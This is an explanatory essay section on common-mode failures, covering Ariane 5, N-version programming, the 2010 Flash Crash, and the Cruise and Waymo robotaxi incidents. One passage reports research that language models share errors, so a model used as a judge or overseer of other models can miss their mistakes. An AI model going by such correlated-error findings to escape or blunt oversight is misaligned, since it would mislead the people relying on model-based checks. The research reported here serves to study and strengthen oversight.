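The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The supplier therefore built a unit that met its specification but was unsuitable for Ariane 5, which in Boehm's terms is a failure of validation.

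The same omission weakened the tests. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done this by mounting the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the problem.

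The project had another opportunity later, when it simulated complete flights on the ground. It originally planned to connect the real guidance units, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models. Its engineers argued that the units had already passed their own tests, that the artificial signals would not be precise enough to check the navigation, and that only a model could simulate failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it clearly better to lose some precision and test the system as a whole.

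Nobody seems to have foreseen this failure, but engineers could have found it with a realistic flight simulation, even without suspecting the conversion. Finding it by reading documents would have been harder, because the source code did not explain why three variables had no protection, and the project had so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption behind this.

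### Why the backup failed too

A backup works well against random failures. If each of two guidance units has a part that wears out on one flight in 1,000, and the units fail independently, both will fail on the same flight only once in a million flights. But a design error will cause the same mistake in both units if they run the same program and measure the same movements.

Let *p* be the chance that a unit fails at random during a flight, and *q* the chance that the flight triggers a design error that all the units share. With *n* identical units, the chance of losing all of them is

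q + (1 − q) × pⁿ.

Adding units reduces only the second term. If *p* and *q* are both one in 1,000, a second unit cuts the risk from about two in 1,000 to just over one in 1,000, and a third or even a tenth unit makes almost no further difference. On Ariane 5, the shared design error caused a common-mode failure that disabled both units within a tenth of a second.

The Inquiry Board found a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" throughout the development of Ariane 5. Stopping the processor after an exception makes sense if the exception means the hardware has broken and a healthy spare is available. On this flight, the same response shut down two healthy units because of an error in a calculation that no longer served any purpose. If the computers had kept running after the error, the flight would probably have continued normally, because the rocket's steering did not depend on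 the alignment program.

The board traced the shutdown rule to the view that software is correct until shown to be at fault. It favoured the opposite assumption, and recommended that sensors such as the guidance units never stop sending their best available data. In a statement issued with the report, *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to switch off the alignment program after lift-off, remove the processor shutdown and test the units' electronics on realistic trajectories.

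The board had blamed "specification and design errors in the software". Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, disagreed. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) argued that the programmers had made no errors. They had written a correct conversion and could not be expected to know how fast a new rocket would fly. He thought it was the job of the engineers responsible for the whole system to decide how much room to leave for a number that depends on the rocket's velocity. If the supplier had built the same conversion into a chip, also with a 16-bit result, the rocket would have been lost in the same way, and he thought it would have been just as wrong to call that a hardware error.

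The two accounts are closer than Le Lann suggests. The board itself reported that the trajectory was missing from the requirements, and ESA acknowledged "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software". The board also wrote that the rocket had considerable redundancy, and ESA noted that the board had not faulted the system's architecture. But Le Lann made an important point about the backup. He called two identical units the weakest redundancy imaginable, because a design fault that affects one identical unit will affect all the others, however many there are.

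Le Lann considered two options acceptable. Engineers could prove the design correct before building it, in which case identical backups would be enough, or they could use backups with different designs. He preferred proof and was developing a method for it at INRIA. But a proof holds only under the conditions it assumes, so someone would still have had to supply Ariane 5's trajectory. He expected his method to force the engineers to ask for it.

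### Programs written separately

The other option, backups with different designs, has a long history in software. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. The theory assumes that the programs fail independently, so that two will very rarely fail on the same input.

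John Knight and Nancy Leveson, whose later work on system accidents appeared in the first section, tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine studied at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and they were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

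The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99 percent of the time. To find out how many shared failures to expect, Knight and Leveson used the failure rate of each program, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

They calculated P₁, the probability that exactly one program fails, in the same way. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the published failure rates, this comes to about 126 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Exactly two programs failed in 551 of these tests, between three and seven failed in 702, and eight failed in the other two.

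About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, some students measured the angle at one of the points. They remembered that the angle can be zero but forgot that it is 180 degrees when the chosen point lies between the other two. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, in which case programmers who never communicate will still make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

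Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had limits. It covered one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Further experiments cannot easily justify assuming independence in the most critical systems, because the required failure rates are too low to measure, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

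A second guidance program written by another team might have saved Ariane 5 if that team had happened to choose a larger number format or to stop the alignment at lift-off. But the team would have worked from the same specification, which left out the Ariane 5 trajectory and required the processor to stop after any exception. Having separate teams write the software protects only against errors in decisions that the specification leaves to them.

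### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models, which learn from large collections of text to answer questions and write computer code, have made it much easier to get a second opinion. Developers often use one model to check another, assuming that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same errors. They compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, using only questions that both models had answered wrongly. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The actual average was 60 percent. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, agreement by chance would be about 13 percent, and the actual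 average was 42 percent.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also agree on them more often than chance. But the agreement can still harm anyone who relies on a second model as a check. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more than others. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

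Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, which marked other models' answers correct if they matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow, and warned of correlated failures when models supervise other models.

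Some of the agreement comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of these, every model chose the same answer, which was marked wrong, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Questions like this inflate the measured correlation, but they are too few to explain the gap between 33 and 60 percent.

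Multiple-choice questions are also very different from guidance software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) studied a closer case by repeating the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. The study used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of those tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

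Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The faulty versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The error appeared in all three programming languages.

Ron and colleagues also simulated majority voting in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of this improvement is due to one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each. Voting is very effective at overruling one bad program, but much less so when two of the three share a fault. The worst groups still failed 419 times.

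Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covered a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. A single program that had passed a basic check solved its problem completely 88 percent of the time, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91 percent. This gain was less than half of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only about a quarter when all five came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

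In this study the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but they counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same tests, whatever their output. Choosing models that complement each other may therefore help with code even if it helps less with factual questions. The benefit was smallest on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted values, where a backup matters most. The programs failed together even more often on these inputs than on ordinary ones.

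## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the harm came from many different trading programs that separate firms had built for their own purposes, whereas the two guidance units on Ariane 5 failed together because they ran the same software. The main US share indices, already down more than 4 percent from the previous day's close, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, recovered almost as quickly, and ended the day about 3 percent down. In their first findings later that month, officials reported no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, according to Compliance Week.

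The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. Its executive summary, reprinted in the Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), describes the sequence of events almost second by second.

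### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, fears about Greek government debt had unsettled the markets, and the buy orders waiting on the futures exchange had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. A large sale fills the highest-priced buy orders first and then lower-priced ones, so it pushes the price down further when fewer orders are waiting.

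At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The New York Times, as quoted in Can Turtles Fly, identified the seller as Waddell & Reed and reported that Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program. The company set the program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

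High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44. In those four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume, and the price fell about 3 percent. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

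With few other buyers left, the fast traders traded mostly with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. The New York Times wrongly reported the net figure of 200 as the total number of contracts bought or sold. Buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

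### How trading volume sped up the selling

The selling program sold faster when trading was heavy, as if a busy market could absorb more. But some of the extra volume came from traders reselling contracts the program had already sold.

A simple example shows how this can get out of control. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute for reasons unrelated to the program. The program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the original sale. Then

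this minute's volume = 20,000 + *k* × 0.09 × last minute's volume.

The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute for three values of *k*, if the volume was 20,000 before it started.

| Minute | *k* = 1 | *k* = 6 | *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,772 | 3,744 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 3,297 | 5,844 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,580 | 8,111 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 3,733 | 10,560 |

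If nobody resells the contracts, the program's sales settle at just under 2,000 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, they settle at about 3,900. Once *k* exceeds 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, each contract sold leads the program to sell more than one in the next minute, and its sales grow until it has nothing left to sell. The program follows the same rule in every case, and the result depends on how other firms' programs respond to its selling.

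The figures in this example are invented, and real traders don't resell every contract a fixed number of times. A panic would also add volume unrelated to resale. But the example matches the official account, in which the program sped up as volume rose, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. A rule that slowed the sale as the price fell could have weakened the loop.

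### Shares at one cent

The stock market's crisis came slightly later and had a different mechanism. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after an unusually large price movement, so that staff could check what was happening. At about 2:45 many of these systems paused at the same time. Staff had to consider whether the prices were data errors, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave the firms with shares they didn't want. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

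Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving. Many came from small investors who had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell automatically if a share falls to a certain price. When there were no serious buyers, an order to sell at the best available price could be matched with a stub quote. Market makers, the firms that had to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times, posted stub quotes as placeholders when they did not want to trade. A stub quote might offer to buy a share at one cent or to sell one at $100,000, and some investors' orders went through at those prices.

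Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 percent of the shares traded were sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel all of these 20,000 trades.

Pausing was a reasonable precaution for each firm, but so many firms paused at once that they made the market worse for everyone else. As with the boiler and the extractor fan, the harm came from the interaction of parts that each worked as intended.

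### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the safeguard, called Stop Logic. CME designed it for cascades of stop orders, in which one automatic sale lowers the price enough to set off the next. It triggers when so few orders are waiting to absorb such a cascade that the E-mini would move by more than six index points, about 0.6 percent of the price at the day's low. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carries out none of them. Trading then restarts with an auction like the one that opens each trading day.

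When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. The selling program responded to the volume traded over a minute, and the pause lasted only five seconds, so the pause cannot have worked mainly by reducing that volume. The program sold faster after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in about six minutes while the price was rising.

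The important change was in other traders' behavior. The regulators' staff found that selling pressure eased during the pause and interest in buying increased. They suggested that before the pause, prices had been moving too fast for longer-term investors and arbitrageurs to supply enough buy orders. The pause gave slower buyers time to act in a tightly coupled market, and the auction let them trade at a single price instead of chasing one that changed every fraction of a second. The price might have recovered anyway, but the timing makes the pause the most likely reason it turned when it did.

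CME's safeguard depends only on whether the price is about to move too far for the orders available. That can happen for many reasons, so nobody at CME had to predict this particular crash for the safeguard to work.

It also helped that the E-mini trades on only one exchange, so a pause there stops all trading in it, whereas shares trade in many places. CME Group, the exchange's owner, pointed out that the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but that brokers' orders then went to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15, and Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after futures trading had resumed. CME had an interest in drawing this contrast, but in the official account, too, many shares fell while futures recovered.

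The SEC soon announced circuit breakers, or automatic trading halts, for every share in the S&P 500. CME has continued to use short pauses. In December 2018, it imposed several 10-second pauses as share futures fell sharply at the start of an overnight session, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). During these pauses, the exchange accepted orders with a price limit but rejected orders to trade at any price.

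### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff concluded that the automated execution of a large sale can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price. Many people criticised the staff's emphasis on one order, and CME Group contested it (Fortune, 2016). CME Group told the SEC that its markets had "functioned properly" that day and that traders had exchanged 5.7 million June E-mini contracts. The fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that total. But this percentage is a poor measure of the sale's effect, which depended on how many buyers were present during the 20 minutes of selling.

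The data company Nanex objected more specifically that the fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, and so sold only to buyers who came to it. Kirilenko and colleagues contrast this claim with Menkveld and Yueshen's finding that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. The market orders undermine the idea that the program was entirely passive.

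Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders, using records of every E-mini transaction that day and on the previous three days. Their description of the fast traders' role changed between versions of the paper. In 2011 they wrote that these firms had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by their responses to the selling. In the 2014 version, they wrote that the firms "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the abstract of the final version, in the *Journal of Finance*, they wrote only that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

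These statements are compatible, because a firm can make a crash worse by trading as it always does. On ordinary days, the fast traders tended to buy just before the price rose, which suggests that they reacted sooner than slower traders. The fast traders were also never able to absorb the fund's sale, since the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries, fast and slow, did not exceed 6,000 contracts at any time in the four days. The study and the official report are not fully independent sources, because the regulators' staff based their account of the futures market partly on an early version of the study.

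On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a day trader in London. The US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. They alleged that he had manipulated the E-mini market over five years and contributed to the crash, according to FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade association.

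According to Hedgeweek's summary of a court order, Sarao's program ran for more than four hours on 6 May and made over 81,000 changes to its orders, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between about $170 million and more than $200 million, and made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell orders waiting on the exchange. They could easily have discouraged buyers, but the program cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall and more than five minutes before the low.

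In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*). In a related civil case, he agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May (CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016)). This is less than admitting that he caused the crash. When he was sentenced to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to it.

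Most of the proposed causes had been present before without a crash. Prosecutors said Sarao had been spoofing for a long time, and the fast traders had followed the same pattern on the previous three days. The fund had made an equally large sale before, but never this fast, which is a good reason to regard its order as the trigger, as the regulators' staff did. Yet the program sold even faster during the recovery, so the speed of the sale was not enough to make prices fall. The crash also required a shortage of buyers, to which Sarao may have contributed.

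Investigators knew who had made every futures trade and when, whereas at Dhahran US commanders had not used the recorders. The trading records still cannot show what would have happened without the fund's order, or without Sarao. The Ariane inquiry could reproduce the rocket's failure in a simulation, but nobody can rerun a market with one trader removed, because the others would have behaved differently too. Investigators can therefore know the sequence of events in detail and still disagree about which participant to blame.

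### Warnings about AI trading systems

The fund's program followed a simple written rule. Financial authorities are now considering what may happen when trading firms rely on learned systems. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said that AI could make markets more efficient, but warned that more advanced trading strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions, then act alike in a crisis and amplify the shock. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* links this risk to firms' use of similar models and data. It also reports that better risk management and more personalised investment strategies could reduce herding.

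This differs from the loop between the fund's program and the fast traders, which followed quite different rules from each other. The firms that all stopped trading shares at 2:45 are a closer parallel. If many firms relied on similar models, a single misleading signal could cause a common-mode failure. Buying models from different companies might not prevent this, if trading systems share errors as often as the language models that Kim and colleagues tested.

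*BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Bank was also warning that firms were already using AI to trade and to assess credit risk. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published on 16 April, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that the Bank was running simulations and working with authorities abroad to understand how AI agents might affect trading. The tests will focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, which a firm cannot find by testing only its own system.

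## Robotaxis in San Francisco, 2023 and 2025

Robotaxis are driverless taxis. They combine learned software, which recognises objects and predicts how they will move, with rules that engineers write for what the car should do next. Two such rules, both cautious, caused harm in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and then pulled over with her underneath. In December 2025, cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for advice from remote staff and blocked streets during an emergency.

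### The collision at 5th and Market

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the 2023 collision. Cruise (2024) published a redacted copy of Exponent's review and a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with officials. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two documents into one timeline. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

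At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody aboard was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then began to cross the street on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

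| Seconds before (−) or after impact with the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The Cruise car starts tracking the pedestrian |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer |
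| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Until the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian and tracked both her and the Nissan. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car reached her, its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. After they collided, it kept losing track of her. The car finally braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

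Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to accept because Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, as she landed, would have avoided contact, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing its lane, which it did because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

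A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and just over one second to brake. Together, these exceed the 2.9 seconds available.

### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's software based the car's response to a collision on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others. Pulling over is sensible after many ordinary collisions. If another vehicle scrapes the side of a robotaxi, for example, there is usually nobody in front of the robotaxi or underneath it, and leaving it in a busy lane could cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance.

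The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term is too strong, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for getting stranded and blocking traffic may also have influenced the company.

The car's response depended on where the software located the impact, which it calculated from the object's tracked position just before the collision. By then the woman was so close that the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it had to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its digital map labelled the lane's edge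 incorrectly, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on.

The car stopped again only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction of the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. The software never recognised that a person was underneath, although her feet and lower legs were visible to one camera throughout.

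Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. The collision therefore resembles a system accident, apart from the wrong label in the map, which was an ordinary component failure. To guard against failing to recognise pedestrians, Cruise's software treated any object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person after a collision. This did not help because the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was.

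Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an accident as an "insane hypothetical". Cruise could have prevented the dragging without predicting the exact sequence, which was very unlikely. A person can end up under a car in many ways, and Koopman recommends that a car never move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. The Cruise car could also have waited for help from remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

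### The suspension and the recall

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that the video it saw at a meeting with Cruise the day after the accident ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. The law firm concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but that internet problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. In both accounts, Cruise did not mention the dragging at the meeting, although more than 100 of its employees had received the information.

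Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and changed how the cars detect collisions. It said a car with the update would have stayed where it was on 2 October. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the flaw could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven little more than five million miles, so driving alone was unlikely to reveal the flaw beforehand.

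The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had begun to investigate whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's closure (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

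### The questions Waymo's cars asked in the blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

The cars followed a suitable rule at dark traffic lights by treating the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they occasionally asked remote staff to confirm this decision before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company added these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed its cars, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. During this outage, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests came in a "concentrated spike". Staff fell behind, and some cars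 waited in the street for an answer.

An example with invented numbers explains why the smaller outages had given no warning. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars send five a minute on a normal day and 15 during a small outage, the staff keep up in both cases. If a large outage raises the rate to 30, then

backlog after *t* minutes = (30 − 20) × *t*.

After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask must wait 15 minutes. Doubling the requests from 15 to 30 a minute turns almost no delay into one that grows until the requests slow down. The requests surge because they have the same cause. On a normal day, cars get confused at different times, so a small team can support a large fleet.

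The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the outage but said that its own delays had contributed. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. A later Fast Company investigation, summarised by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo in *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, found that one robotaxi had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Public hearings established that Waymo cars had stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600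 times that day, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. If these second-hand figures are right, there was roughly one long stop for every four or five successful crossings, though some of the stops may have happened away from traffic lights.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo updated its whole fleet with information about regional power outages so that the cars would cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews. In the example above, the update would prevent the backlog if it reduced the number of requests by more than a third.

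The update applies only to power cuts, and any other event that confuses many cars at once could overload the staff again. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman said regulators should now require some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted federal rules for remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the stoppage, and the DMV was already drafting standards for remote drivers.

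Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock during the city's Independence Day celebrations on 4 July 2026. Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

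Cruise's car moved when it should have waited for a person, and Waymo's cars made almost the opposite mistake by waiting too long. A general instruction to be more cautious would not have settled either case, because the safer choice depends on the conditions. After a collision with a pedestrian, waiting a few seconds does very little harm. When hundreds of cars are waiting at junctions during an emergency, each extra minute may delay a fire truck. Each company's rule worked in the conditions its designers had in mind, as did the Ariane 5 rule that shut down a guidance computer after any exception.

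### Fewer crashes and new failures

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless much better than that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Waymo's own safety researchers, Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found 80 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury than human benchmarks predict, and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. The second, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and compared eleven types of crash separately. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell by a statistically significant amount.

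Waymo's cars also led to fewer insurance claims than human drivers did. Over 25.3 million miles, they had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars that have driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from how Waymo's researchers counted crashes, or from the age of the cars that people drive.

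Even so, a large reduction leaves room for failures that human drivers would not produce. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi avoids 80 percent of these but adds a new kind of crash once every 10 million miles, the worst rate in Cruise's estimate. Its total is then

0.2 × 4 + 0.1 = 0.9 injury crashes per million miles.

This is still 77.5 percent below the human rate. The new kind of crash barely changes the average, and measuring its rate directly would take far more driving than measuring the total crash rate.

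An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose each of 800 cars gets stuck for one hour in every 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, there are usually no more than two cars stuck in the city at a time, and hardly anyone notices. If the cause is shared, the rate per car is the same, but no cars get stuck for nearly six weeks and then all 800 get stuck in the same hour. Human drivers make more mistakes, but robotaxis are more likely to get stuck together because they all rely on the same few people to answer their queries.

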